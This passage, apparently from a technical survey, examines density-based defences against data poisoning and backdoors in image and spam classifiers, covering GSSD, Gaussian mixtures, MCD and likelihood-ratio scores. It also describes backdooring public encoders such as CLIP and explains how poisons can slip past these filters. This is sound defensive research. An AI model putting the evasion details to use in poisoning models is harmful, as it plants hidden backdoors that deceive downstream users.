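The split in step 4 uses fixed shares of the target class. For non-disruptive poisoning, GSSD keeps the least suspicious 30%, relabels the most suspicious 15% as the most likely other class, and ignores the rest. With 5,000 poisons and 5,000 clean target images, it keeps 3,000 examples, relabels 1,500 and ignores 5,500. Even if all the kept examples are clean, it loses or mislabels 2,000 clean images. That is 40% of the clean images in the target class, but only 4.4% of those in the whole dataset.

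Fixed shares work less well when poisons are rarer. If only 1% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned, the target class has 500 poisons and 5,000 clean images, and GSSD relabels 825 of them, so at least 325 clean images receive a wrong label. At this poisoning rate, clean accuracy was 3.5 to 4 percentage points below that of an undefended model, though the relabelling may not be the only cause.

For disruptive poisoning, GSSD keeps only 15% of the class and relabels nothing. The clean-label attack that Sabolić and colleagues tested poisoned 1,250 of the 5,000 target images. Keeping 750 images discards at least 3,000 of the 3,750 clean ones, but the resulting classifier still had 92.8% clean accuracy.

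### Results and the comparison of extractors

Sabolić and colleagues report that GSSD averaged 92.6% clean accuracy and a 0.48% attack success rate over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, though the seven accuracies in their table average 92.8%. Without a defence, accuracy averaged 94.7% and attack success ranged from 65% to 100%, so GSSD stopped nearly all the attacks but lowered accuracy by about two points. On the 30-class ImageNet subset, GSSD averaged 93.9% accuracy and 0.59% attack success over three attacks. On a set of faces, the averages were 94.8% and 0.22%.

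The 2022 defence built on self-supervised features kept attack success below 2% for six of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks. The other attack, Adap-Blend, which aims to stop poisons from separating from clean examples in feature space, succeeded 99.97% of the time. GSSD held Adap-Blend to 0.22%, so the result depends on how a defence uses self-supervised features as well as on the features themselves.

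To test the features themselves, Sabolić and colleagues ran GSSD with three feature extractors. BadNets stamps a small patch on the image, Blend mixes in a faint second picture, and WaNet slightly warps the image. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate:

| Feature extractor | BadNets | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the poisoned labels | 75.1%, 6.00% | 76.7%, 76.40% | 92.4%, 0.42% |
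| CLIP | 91.1%, 0.10% | 93.0%, 0.88% | 94.0%, 0.81% |
| SimCLR | 91.7%, 0.14% | 92.2%, 0.77% | 93.7%, 1.35% |

The poisoned classifier's features failed badly against Blend. Against BadNets they stopped most of the attack, but accuracy fell to 75.1%, which would make the model of little use. All three extractors worked against WaNet, an exception that Sabolić and colleagues note but don't explain. Filtering with the poisoned classifier's own features is therefore a serious risk, though whether it does harm, and how much, depends on the attack.

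CLIP performed about as well as SimCLR, so using it could save the defender the time spent training SimCLR. That training took 36% of GSSD's total running time on CIFAR-10 and 74% on the ImageNet subset.

In *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense*, a more recent paper by the same group, Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić (2025) treat the correct labels as unknown and alternate between inferring them and training the classifier. They report that this outperformed earlier defences in all their tests, including one with a thousand classes and one with several attacks in the same dataset. They also report that newer self-supervised encoders can improve it further.

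### Poisoned encoders

A public encoder may itself contain a backdoor. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) describes two ways to insert one. An attacker can fine-tune a clean encoder so that any image with the trigger gets the features of a chosen class, then distribute the altered version. The attacker can also add triggered images to the data that someone else uses to train an encoder.

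*BadEncoder* (2021) demonstrated the first method by fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder on CIFAR-10's training images, since CLIP's own training data was unavailable. The attack succeeded at a high rate against classifiers built on the altered encoder. Those classifiers kept their accuracy on clean images, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the attack.

The second method needs very few poisons. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) note that an attack can succeed almost every time after poisoning just 0.01% of CLIP's training data. They also found an unintentional backdoor in CC3M, a public dataset of captioned web images, and in a popular OpenCLIP model trained on it.

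Such an encoder could defeat a likelihood filter, because it would give Alice's triggered images features typical of the target class. Sabolić and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to guarantee that a public encoder is clean, but neither they nor Dey and Islam tested their filters with a poisoned one.

People who train encoders can clean their data before training. Huang and colleagues found that poisoned examples have much sparser neighbourhoods in CLIP's feature space than clean ones, and that standard local outlier detection methods detect them. These methods could scan CC3M in 15 minutes on four GPUs. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) applies the same approach to the automated collection of training images for encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2, and evaluates twenty detectors on 176,200 images.

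Bob usually has only the finished encoder. *SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng et al., 2024) describes a scan for this situation and tests it on 1,200 encoders. The scan's average detection success rate was 82.2% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, so a clean result does not prove that an encoder is safe.

Bob can also limit the damage by using the public encoder only as a filter and training a separate network on the examples it keeps, as Dey and Islam did. His final model then does not inherit the encoder's weights, so a backdoor in the encoder can hurt him only by helping poisons past the filter. If he fine-tuned the same encoder instead, his model could also inherit the backdoor directly.

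## Fitting a density to each class

Once Bob has chosen his features, he needs a density p(f(x)|y) for every class. In Yaseen and colleagues' procedure, Charlie supplied the class means and the filter used an identity covariance, so Bob had nothing to estimate. With a public encoder or a self-supervised network, he has to fit the densities to his own labelled images, some of which are poisons. A simple density may fit the clean images badly, but a flexible one may fit the poisons so well that the filter keeps them.

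### One Gaussian per class

Suppose class c has N_c examples with features z_i = f(x_i), each a list of d numbers. The standard estimates of the mean and covariance are

μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ_i z_i

Σ_c = (1/N_c) Σ_i (z_i − μ_c)(z_i − μ_c)ᵀ

where the sums run over the examples labelled c. Defenders often use a simpler covariance than this:

- **Identity:** every feature has variance 1 and there are no correlations, so Bob estimates only the mean.
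- **Diagonal:** each feature has its own variance, but the model still ignores correlations.
- **Shared:** all classes use one matrix, the average of the Σ_c weighted by class size.
- **Full:** each class keeps its own Σ_c.

A diagonal covariance ignores correlations between features, which can matter a great deal. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An example that lies 1.5 above the mean on one and 1.5 below it on the other is very unusual. Its squared distance from the mean is 45 with the full covariance but only 4.5 with the diagonal one. The diagonal covariance gives the same distance to an example that lies 1.5 above the mean on both features.

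A shared covariance captures correlations but assumes that all classes have the same spread. If one class has a standard deviation of 1 and an equally large class has 3, the shared standard deviation is about 2.2. A poisoned example that is four standard deviations from the mean of the tighter class then appears to be only 1.8 standard deviations away.

A covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries. With 512 features, a common number for small image networks, that makes 131,328:

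| Covariance | Numbers to estimate per class | Total for ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 512 | 5,120 |
| Diagonal | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| Shared | 512, plus 131,328 in common | 136,448 |
| Full | 131,840 | 1,318,400 |

Li and colleagues point out that fitting a full covariance requires at least as many examples as features. Strictly, it requires one more, because Bob must also estimate the mean from them. With fewer, the examples do not vary in some directions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse and Bob cannot compute the density.

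A filter does no better with just enough examples to fit the covariance. With 513 examples in 512 dimensions, the fitted covariance rescales the space so that every example lies at the same distance from the mean, and Bob cannot rank them. In general, the squared distances of a class's own examples average d, and none can exceed N_c − 1. With 600 examples, the average is 512 and a poisoned example can score at most 599. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, which raises the maximum to 4,999 and leaves room for an outlier to stand out.

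Even then, a few directions can dominate the distance. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) writes the covariance in terms of its eigenvectors u_i, the directions along which the features vary independently, and the variances λ_i along them. The squared distance becomes

Σ_i (u_iᵀ(z − μ_c))² / λ_i

so directions with little variance get the most weight. A deviation of 0.1 where the variance is 0.0001 adds 100 to the sum, while a deviation of 3 where the variance is 1 adds only 9. The smallest variances are also the hardest to estimate from few examples.

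### How well a Gaussian describes deep features

Methods for detecting test images from outside a classifier's classes usually use the shared covariance. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced many of its failures to the lengths of the feature vectors. In a Gaussian with a thousand or so features, the length hardly varies between examples. In SwinV2-B, an accurate ImageNet classifier with 1,024 features, it varied far more than the fitted Gaussians predicted, both within and between classes. Images with long feature vectors were far from every class mean whether or not they belonged to ImageNet, and outside images with short feature vectors were mistaken for ImageNet images.

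Researchers divided each feature vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance. This reduced a measure of the difference between the class variances and the shared variance from 0.26 to 0.12. They then tested 44 ImageNet networks on five sets of foreign images, with thresholds that accepted 95% of genuine images. On average, the share of foreign images wrongly accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Three networks did not improve, including two whose feature lengths were already close to those expected under a Gaussian.

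Poor fit also affects which clean images a filter discards. The genuine images that SwinV2-B's threshold rejected came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 afterwards. A shared covariance that suited every class would have spread the rejections more evenly. A poison filter with the same fault could remove many clean images from some classes and few from others. However, Müller and Hein fitted their densities to clean data, so the benefit of normalisation against poisons is untested. Dey and Islam's class-mean check used vectors of length 1, but they did not compare it with a version that kept the original lengths.

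The choice of layer also affects the fit. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) found that the same Gaussian method separates foreign images much better with features from some layers than from others. One remedy is to combine several layers using weights learned from known outliers. However, these weights may suit only similar outliers, and a defender without confirmed poisons cannot learn them this way.

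*MahaVar* (2026) still starts from one Gaussian per class with a shared covariance and describes normalisation as a way to bring the features closer to that assumption. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* cautions that well-separated features do not necessarily improve detection.

### Several Gaussians per class

Airliners on a runway and fighter jets in the sky are both airplanes, but their features may form two clusters, with a single Gaussian's mean in the empty space between them. A Gaussian mixture with several components per class can cover both:

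p(z|y) = Σ_j π_j N(z; μ_j, Σ_j)

The weights π_j add up to 1. The best parameters have no direct formula because the component each example came from is unknown. Expectation-maximization (EM) therefore estimates them by alternating between two steps.

In the **expectation step**, Bob uses the current parameters to compute the probability that component j produced example i:

r_ij = π_j N(z_i; μ_j, Σ_j) / Σ_l π_l N(z_i; μ_l, Σ_l)

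In the **maximization step**, he re-estimates each component, counting every example in proportion to these probabilities. With n examples in the class and n_j = Σ_i r_ij,

π_j = n_j / n

μ_j = (1/n_j) Σ_i r_ij z_i

Σ_j = (1/n_j) Σ_i r_ij (z_i − μ_j)(z_i − μ_j)ᵀ

Each round raises the likelihood of the data or leaves it unchanged. The procedure can settle on a poor solution, so the starting values matter.

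More components generally allow a higher likelihood, so likelihood alone cannot determine how many to use. A component could even shrink onto a single example and give it an unlimited density. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for every parameter. In the form that Li and colleagues use, lower is better:

BIC = ½ |θ| log n − log-likelihood

Here |θ| is the number of parameters and n is the number of examples. With 24,000 examples, the penalty is about 5.04 per parameter. A component with 512 features and a diagonal covariance has 1,024 parameters, so it must raise the log-likelihood by about 5,160 to be worth including. A component with a full covariance would have to raise the log-likelihood by more than 660,000.

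Müller and Hein report that Gaussian mixtures have detected foreign images in small settings, with changes to how the network is trained, but that attempts to add them to networks already trained on ImageNet have so far failed.

### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow, the density model that GSSD uses for each class, can represent clusters with almost any shape. A reversible neural network g_y transforms the features of class y into a standard Gaussian. The density of the original features follows from the change-of-variables formula:

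log p(z|y) = log N(g_y(z); 0, I) + log |det ∂g_y(z)/∂z|

The last term accounts for how much g_y stretches or compresses the space around z. With a single feature and g_y(z) = (z − μ)/σ, the derivative is 1/σ, and the formula gives the Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A real flow chains many simple transformations, each designed so that its Jacobian determinant is quick to compute. Training adjusts the transformations to maximise the average log-density of the class's examples.

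Sabolić and colleagues fit their flows to features because density models fitted directly to pixels can give high densities to images unlike any in the training data.

### Poisons in the data being fitted

All these methods fit the density to whatever carries the label. Suppose a class has one feature, and its clean examples have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attacker adds poisons until they make up 10% of the class, and their features have mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5. A single Gaussian fitted to the whole class has

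mean = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

variance = 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5² = 3.175

so its standard deviation is 1.78. Most of the extra variance comes from the gap between the groups. If Bob fits two Gaussians instead, EM can recover both groups almost exactly and give the poisons a component of their own.

| Density fitted to the class | Typical clean example (0) | Less typical clean example (2) | Typical poison (5) |
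|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian, clean examples only | 0.40 | 0.054 | 0.0000015 |
| One Gaussian, all examples | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.0092 |
| Two Gaussians, all examples | 0.36 | 0.049 | 0.080 |

The contaminated single Gaussian gives the typical poison a density about 6,000 times too high. It still ranks poisons below most clean examples, but a threshold based on its spread is unreliable. Suppose Bob discards everything more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean, which would be 1% of a true Gaussian. This rule removes practically all the poisons with the clean fit, but with the contaminated fit it keeps everything from −4.1 to 5.1, including 57% of the poisons. The mixture gives the typical poison a higher density than a clean example at 2, so a likelihood filter would discard the clean example first.

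The choice of covariance determines how much a cluster of poisons can hide itself. If a share ε of the class sits at distance δ from the clean mean, the centre of the cluster is (1 − ε)δ from the fitted mean, and the gap adds ε(1 − ε)δ² to the variance in that direction. However large δ becomes, the squared distance in units of the fitted variance cannot exceed

(1 − ε)²δ² / (ε(1 − ε)δ²) = (1 − ε)/ε

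With a full covariance and 10% poisons, the limit on the squared distance is 9, or three standard deviations, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation across hundreds of features. If half the class is poisoned, the limit falls to 1.

The effect is weaker when ten equally large classes share a covariance. If only one class is poisoned, the limit at 10% rises to 90. The identity covariance has no limit, because the poisons can move the mean but cannot widen the spread. The poisons therefore have less influence on it, although it often fits clean features worse.

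A similar problem arises in detecting foreign test images. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) assumes that outliers among the training features distort the covariance. Foreign images in the direction of the outliers can then appear closer to the class than they should.

### Trimmed estimation

Fitting the Gaussian to only part of each class can limit contamination. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator searches for the subset of K_c examples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. A smaller determinant means the examples are spread over a smaller volume, so MCD tends to select a compact group and exclude outliers.

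Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*, applied MCD to the features of neural networks. Checking every subset would take far too long, so they used an approximation for each class:

1. Pick K_c examples at random, where K_c is (N_c + d + 1)/2 rounded down, and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Measure the distance of every example in the class from that mean, using that covariance.
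3. Replace the subset with the K_c closest examples and recompute the mean and covariance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the determinant stops falling. They stopped after two rounds because more made little difference.

They then averaged the class covariances into one shared matrix, weighted by subset size.

In the one-feature example, MCD keeps the half of the data with the smallest variance, which lies in the middle of the clean group. The estimated mean is 0. The standard deviation of this half is only 0.42, because trimming removes the clean tails along with the poison, but the usual Gaussian correction raises it to 1.12. Bob's rule of 2.58 standard deviations then removes nearly all the poisoned examples and 0.4% of the clean ones.

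An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that an attacker has to replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For the ordinary mean, one example is enough. For the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), the share is about (N_c − d + 1)/(2N_c), where N_c is the number of examples in the class and d is the number of features. With 512 features, it is 45% for a class of 5,000 examples, 24% for 1,000 and 7% for 600.

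This guarantee covers only unlimited damage, and smaller errors can still ruin a filter. Lee and colleagues' theorem for their method assumes that the outliers are more widely scattered than the clean examples, but an attacker who makes 50 poisons for one target may produce a tight cluster. Suppose the poisons have half the standard deviation of the clean examples in each of 512 directions. A subset containing one fifth poisons then has about 0.85 times the clean variance in every direction except the one separating the two groups. Since 0.85⁵¹¹ is about 10⁻³⁶, the subset's covariance determinant is far smaller than that of clean examples alone, even though the gap between the groups raises the variance in the remaining direction. The search would therefore favor a subset that includes the poisons.

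Lee and colleagues tested MCD as a way to classify images despite wrong labels, without removing any examples or retraining the network. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with some labels changed at random, fitted one Gaussian per class to the features, and classified test images with Bayes' rule. For DenseNet-100, the test accuracies were as follows:

| Wrong labels | Network's own output | Gaussians, ordinary estimates | Gaussians, MCD |
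|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 20% | 81.0% | 85.1% | 86.5% |
| 40% | 72.3% | 76.8% | 80.3% |
| 60% | 55.4% | 60.1% | 67.7% |

At 20%, most of the improvement came from using Gaussians at all, and trimming added 1.4 points, compared with 7.5 points at 60%. Trimming helped ResNet-34 less, raising accuracy from 42.8% to 44.9% at 60%. In a separate comparison on that network, a shared covariance worked better than the identity matrix.

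Random label errors are easier to trim than a consistent attack because they scatter a class's outliers over all the other classes. In a test closer to an attack, the experimenters changed 40% of the labels and gave all the mislabeled examples from each class the same wrong label. A version that combined Gaussians from several layers raised DenseNet's accuracy from 56.3% to 86.4%, but raised ResNet's only from 58.1% to 61.6%.

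### Removing poisoned components

A mixture model tends to group poisons into separate components, which helps a defender who can identify those components. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried to do this for a spam filter. Their attacker sent emails that the filter's owner would label as spam but that contained words typical of legitimate email. They modelled spam with two components and initialised one with the word frequencies of legitimate email before running EM. After fitting, they discarded the component whose emails mostly fitted the legitimate model better.

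One experiment started with a clean model, and the attack arrived in a new batch. Accuracy stayed around 90% with up to 100,000 attack emails, compared with about 8,000 genuine spam emails. BIC selected two components at every attack size.

Li and colleagues extended the idea to any number of classes and components. Their defence needs no clean examples and does not have to know which classes are poisoned:

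1. Fit a mixture to each class with EM, using BIC to choose the number of components. Assign each example to the component of its class that gives it the highest likelihood.
2. For each component in turn, calculate how BIC would change if the component were removed or revised. Removal sends all its examples to whichever remaining components explain them best, in any class. Revision sends away only the examples that another class explains better and refits the component to the rest.
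3. Make the one change that lowers BIC most, and update the components that received examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no change lowers BIC.
5. Drop every example that ended up in a class other than its labelled one, then train the classifier on the rest.

Moving a truck mislabelled as "deer" to the "truck" class should raise its likelihood, and removing a component lowers the parameter penalty, so both parts of BIC can improve. The defence compares an example's likelihood across classes, so it needs no threshold. The search changes one component at a time, so it may miss a better combination of changes.

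The comparison works when poisons resemble another class. A distorted backdoor poison that resembles no class would probably survive filtering. If 500 such poisons have their own component with 512 features and a diagonal covariance, removing that component lowers the BIC penalty by about 5,160, or roughly 10 per poison. If moving the poisons to other components would reduce each one's log-likelihood by more than that, BIC favours keeping the component. Li and colleagues exclude backdoors from their scope.

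### Results on email

Their email experiment used TREC05, a public collection of spam and legitimate messages. After preprocessing, the training set had 8,835 genuine spam emails and 8,651 legitimate ones. In the largest attack on a single class, they added 6,000 legitimate emails labelled as spam, so about 40% of the emails labelled spam were poisoned. Each mixture component was a distribution over words rather than a Gaussian.

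The attack cut the accuracy of a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, from 95.22% to 74.95%. Filtering with the BIC defence raised it to 93.29%. The accuracy of a recurrent neural network fell from 96.32% to 80.28% and recovered to 94.24%.

Li and colleagues compared this with a k-nearest-neighbour defence, which flags an email if the most common label among its ten nearest neighbours differs from its own:

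| Defence | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy of the support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 74.95% |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.61% | 21.22% | 77.51% |
| BIC | 88.65% | 6.52% | 93.29% |

The BIC defence removed about 5,320 poisons and 1,140 clean emails, while the neighbour defence removed about 3,460 poisons and 3,710 clean emails. With so many poisons, a mislabelled email often has mislabelled neighbours, which may share its wrong label. The BIC defence left about 680 poisons in the data, but accuracy still recovered to within two points of the unpoisoned level.

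BIC filtering's advantage over the neighbour defence shrank when both classes were poisoned. With 4,000 poisons labelled as legitimate email and 2,000 as spam, BIC filtering removed 81.4% of the poisons and 11.3% of the clean emails, while the neighbour defence removed 82.6% and 14.5%. The support vector machine reached 87.3% accuracy after BIC filtering and 83.7% after the neighbour defence.

### Results on image features

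For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used the first five classes, with 4,000 clean training images in each. The smallest attack added 800 further images from one class, with their labels spread across the other four classes. The largest did the same with 800 images from each class, making 4,000 poisons. The team fitted the mixtures, with diagonal covariances, to 512 features from a ResNet-18's last layer before classification.

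They also tested a defence based on singular value decomposition (SVD). It calculates how each example would change the weights of the classifier's output layer, finds the direction in which these changes are largest overall, and removes the examples whose changes go furthest in that direction. They gave this defence the true number of poisons, which a real defender would not know. Without an attack, the classifier had 86.3% clean accuracy.

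| Poisons | Defence | True positive rate | False positive rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | None | – | – | 85.0% |
| 800 | BIC | 92.8% | 4.9% | 86.2% |
| 800 | Nearest neighbours | 90.3% | 46.3% | 71.5% |
| 800 | SVD | 36.5% | 2.5% | 85.8% |
| 4,000 | None | – | – | 74.3% |
| 4,000 | BIC | 92.9% | 16.3% | 84.2% |
| 4,000 | Nearest neighbours | 80.1% | 44.8% | 67.5% |
| 4,000 | SVD | 36.6% | 12.7% | 78.1% |

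The BIC defence removed 742 of the 800 poisons and 988 clean images, about 1.3 clean images per poison removed. The neighbour defence removed nearly 13 clean images per poison, and the classifier trained on the remaining data was much worse than one trained with no defence. In the largest attack, the BIC defence removed 3,716 poisons and 3,252 clean images.

The mixtures often placed the CIFAR-10 poisons in separate components. In the attack with 3,200 poisons, the defence removed 29 of the 90 components and revised none. In the email attack, where poisons and clean emails were harder to separate, it removed 15 and revised 18. The 90 image components averaged about 260 examples each, far too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for 512 features.

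These results look surprisingly good for features that may have come from a poisoned classifier. The 2022 version of the paper says the features came from the classifier under attack, which would have learned from the poisoned labels. The 2023 version describes the classifier only as pretrained. Features from a poisoned classifier were nearly useless in Dey and Islam's dog-to-cat test, but the attacker in that test chose the false labels to teach the classifier a consistent pattern. Here, the images of each poisoned class received four different false labels, and the network may have found these harder to learn.

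The defence removed far fewer clean images on STL-10, a set of larger photographs, where Li and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-34. With 500 poisons among 2,500 clean images, it removed 402 poisons and only 7 clean images. Clean accuracy rose from 81.7% to 89.0%, compared with 90.3% without an attack. Better features from pretraining may explain why fewer clean images were lost, but the images and the network also changed, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause.

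On MNIST, where diagonal Gaussians were fitted directly to pixels, the neighbour defence did better than the BIC defence. In the largest attack, it removed 98.2% of poisons and 1.9% of clean images using ten neighbours, compared with 93.2% and 5.3% for the BIC defence. With three neighbours, it removed only 74.0% of the poisons, and a defender without clean data would have had difficulty choosing between the two settings. The neighbour defence took two seconds, while the BIC defence took about seven minutes, nearly as long as training the classifier.

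## Scoring examples and setting the threshold

Bob can use the density for each class to compute how likely an example's features are under its claimed label and under every other label. He then has to turn these likelihoods into a score and decide which scores are too low. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations in this section assume he knows each class's true mean and covariance, so they describe the best he could do.

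### Three scores on the same points

Bob can use one of three scores. The first is the likelihood under the claimed label, which Yaseen and colleagues' filter uses. The second is GSSD's density ratio, which compares that likelihood with the highest likelihood under any other class. The third is the posterior.

Suppose there are two features and two equally common classes, dogs centred at (0, 0) and fish centred at (6, 0), each with unit covariance. Every example in the table is labelled "dog".

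| Example | Features | Likelihood for dog | Density ratio | Posterior for dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | (0, 1) | 0.097 | 66 million | 0.99999998 |
| Unusual dog | (0, 3) | 0.0018 | 66 million | 0.99999998 |
| Poison halfway to the fish | (3, 0) | 0.0018 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Collision poison | (6, 0) | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Distorted poison, far from both classes | (0, 9) | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 66 million | 0.99999998 |

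All three scores catch the collision poison. The likelihood gives the halfway poison and the unusual dog the same value, so Bob cannot use it to discard one and keep the other. The ratio and the posterior separate them easily, but they rate the distorted poison as highly as a typical dog. If u is an example's position along the line from the dog mean to the fish mean, the log of the ratio is 18 − 6u. Distance perpendicular to that line lowers both densities by the same factor, so it does not change the ratio. A poison whose features match those of a typical dog would pass all three tests.

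With two equally common classes, the posterior is R/(1 + R), where R is the density ratio, so the posterior and the ratio rank examples identically. With K equally common classes, the posterior odds lie between R/(K − 1) and R, and this difference seldom changes the ranking much. Unequal class frequencies matter more. If dogs are a tenth as common as fish, the posterior odds of "dog" against "fish" fall tenfold for every example labelled "dog", and a posterior filter will discard more real dogs.

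Bob can also take the posterior from an ordinary classifier, without fitting any densities. Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained a small network on the poisoned data and discarded the examples whose claimed labels it found improbable. They used a high learning rate and stopped training early so that the network would not memorise the wrong labels. The attacks they considered aimed to lower overall accuracy. Backdoors are harder to detect with this score. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) notes that networks generally learn backdoor examples more easily than clean ones, which gives the poisons a low training loss. Since that loss is the negative log of the posterior for the claimed label, a rule that discards examples with low posteriors would keep them.

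The best score depends on how the poisons are distributed. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the test that catches the most poisons at a given false positive rate thresholds the density of clean examples divided by the density of poisons. If the poisons resemble clean examples of one other class, this is the density ratio for the two classes. If they are equally likely to be anywhere in feature space, the poison density is constant and only the likelihood matters. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses the same argument to justify distance from the nearest class mean as a test for foreign images.

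Bob doesn't know which kind of poison he has, so he could discard an example if either its likelihood or its ratio is too low. If each rule alone discards 1% of the clean data, the two together discard at most 2%. But the likelihood rule catches distorted poisons only if they did not influence the density estimate, and in GSSD they did.

### The trade-off in two dimensions

With two features and unit covariance, a likelihood filter with its cut-off at distance r from the class mean discards a fraction exp(−r²/2) of the clean examples. Out of 10,000 clean examples, it discards about 1,353 at r = 2, 111 at r = 3, and 3 at r = 4.

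The number of poisons the same cut-off catches depends on their distance from the mean of their claimed class. Suppose they form a cluster with the same spread as a clean class, centred at distance δ from that mean. The share outside the circle can then be calculated from the noncentral chi-square distribution, which describes squared distances from a point other than the cluster's centre.

| Distance δ of the poisons' centre | Caught at r = 2 | Caught at r = 3 | Caught at r = 4 |
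|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 21.4% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 88.7% | 56.7% | 19.7% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 87.4% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 98.3% | 86.7% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.2% |

If 100 poisons centred at distance 4 are mixed with 10,000 clean examples, tightening the cut-off from 4 to 3 catches about 32 more poisons and discards 108 more clean examples. Tightening it from 3 to 2 catches only 11 more poisons and discards another 1,242 clean examples. An ROC curve, like the one Yaseen and colleagues plotted for MNIST, shows this trade-off at every threshold.

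### The effect of dimension

The likelihood becomes less sensitive to poisoned examples as the number of features d grows. With unit covariance, the squared distance of a clean example from its class mean averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). Shifting the mean of the poisoned examples by δ from the class mean adds δ² to their average squared distance. This increase stands out only if it is large compared with the standard deviation, so the required δ grows roughly as the fourth root of d.

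The table gives the cut-off that discards 1% of clean examples and the shift at which it catches half the poisons:

| Features | Cut-off distance | Shift needed with the likelihood | Shift needed with the density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 64 | 9.7 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| 512 | 24.3 | 8.8 | 2.3 |

For a poison that lands in another known class, the density ratio avoids this problem. Let μ_y be the mean of the claimed class, μ_k the mean of the class the poison resembles, and δ the distance between them. With unit covariance, the log of the ratio is

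½‖f(x) − μ_k‖² − ½‖f(x) − μ_y‖² = ½δ² − δu

where u is again the position along the line from μ_y to μ_k. All the other directions have dropped out. For clean examples of class y, u has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For the poisons, it has mean δ and the same standard deviation. Discarding examples with u above 2.33 costs 1% of the clean data in class y and catches half the poisons when δ = 2.33, whatever the number of features.

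The likelihood ratio detects far more poisons than the likelihood when the class means are farther apart. If the means are 6 apart in 512 dimensions and the threshold discards 1% of the clean examples, the likelihood catches about 11% of the poisons and the ratio catches over 99.9%.

This derivation assumes that both classes are Gaussian with the same known covariance, that their means are known exactly, and that the poisons are distributed like clean examples of class k. If the shared covariance is not the identity, δ is the Mahalanobis distance between the means. The derivation also covers only one rival class. With nine rivals, a clean dog image could resemble any of nine other classes. If all nine means are equally far from the dog mean, limiting each rival to a ninth of the 1% raises the required distance to at most about 3.1.

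In practice, some features carry more information than others. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and used distance to the nearest class mean to detect images from a different dataset, CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 images were clearly farther away only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The remaining directions added similar amounts to the distances of both groups and obscured the difference.

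Ren and colleagues proposed subtracting a background distance, measured with a single Gaussian fitted to all the classes together. This Gaussian nearly matches the class Gaussians in uninformative directions, so the contributions of those directions cancel. In a simulation where only one direction was informative, the area under the ROC curve rose from 83.1% to 100%. On the CIFAR images it rose from 75.0% to 81.1%.

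The correction helped most with networks that had not been fine-tuned on the classes. For one pretrained vision transformer, it raised the area from 67.2% to 79.9%. After fine-tuning, the plain distance did slightly better, with 94.4% compared to 93.1% for the corrected distance. Bob could adapt the correction by using the distance to the claimed class instead of the nearest one, particularly if he relies on a public encoder.

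Like the density ratio, the background score can fail to distinguish a poisoned example from a typical one. In the example with dogs and fish, the background Gaussian has its mean at (3, 0), with a variance of 10 along the line between the classes and 1 across it. The typical dog at (0, 1) has a squared distance of 1 from the dog mean and 1.9 from the background mean, a difference of −0.9. The distorted poison at (0, 9) has squared distances of 81 and 81.9, so the difference is also −0.9.

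### Base rates

Suppose Bob has 50,000 training examples and a filter with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. The number of clean examples he loses for each poison removed depends heavily on how common the poisons are:

| Poisons in the data | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed | Poisons left | Clean examples lost per poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (10%) | 4,750 | 2,250 | 250 | 0.5 |
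| 500 (1%) | 475 | 2,475 | 25 | 5.2 |
| 50 (0.1%) | about 48 | about 2,498 | 2 or 3 | 53 |
| None | 0 | 2,500 | 0 | – |

If π is the share of poisons, the last column equals

false positive rate × (1 − π) / (true positive rate × π)

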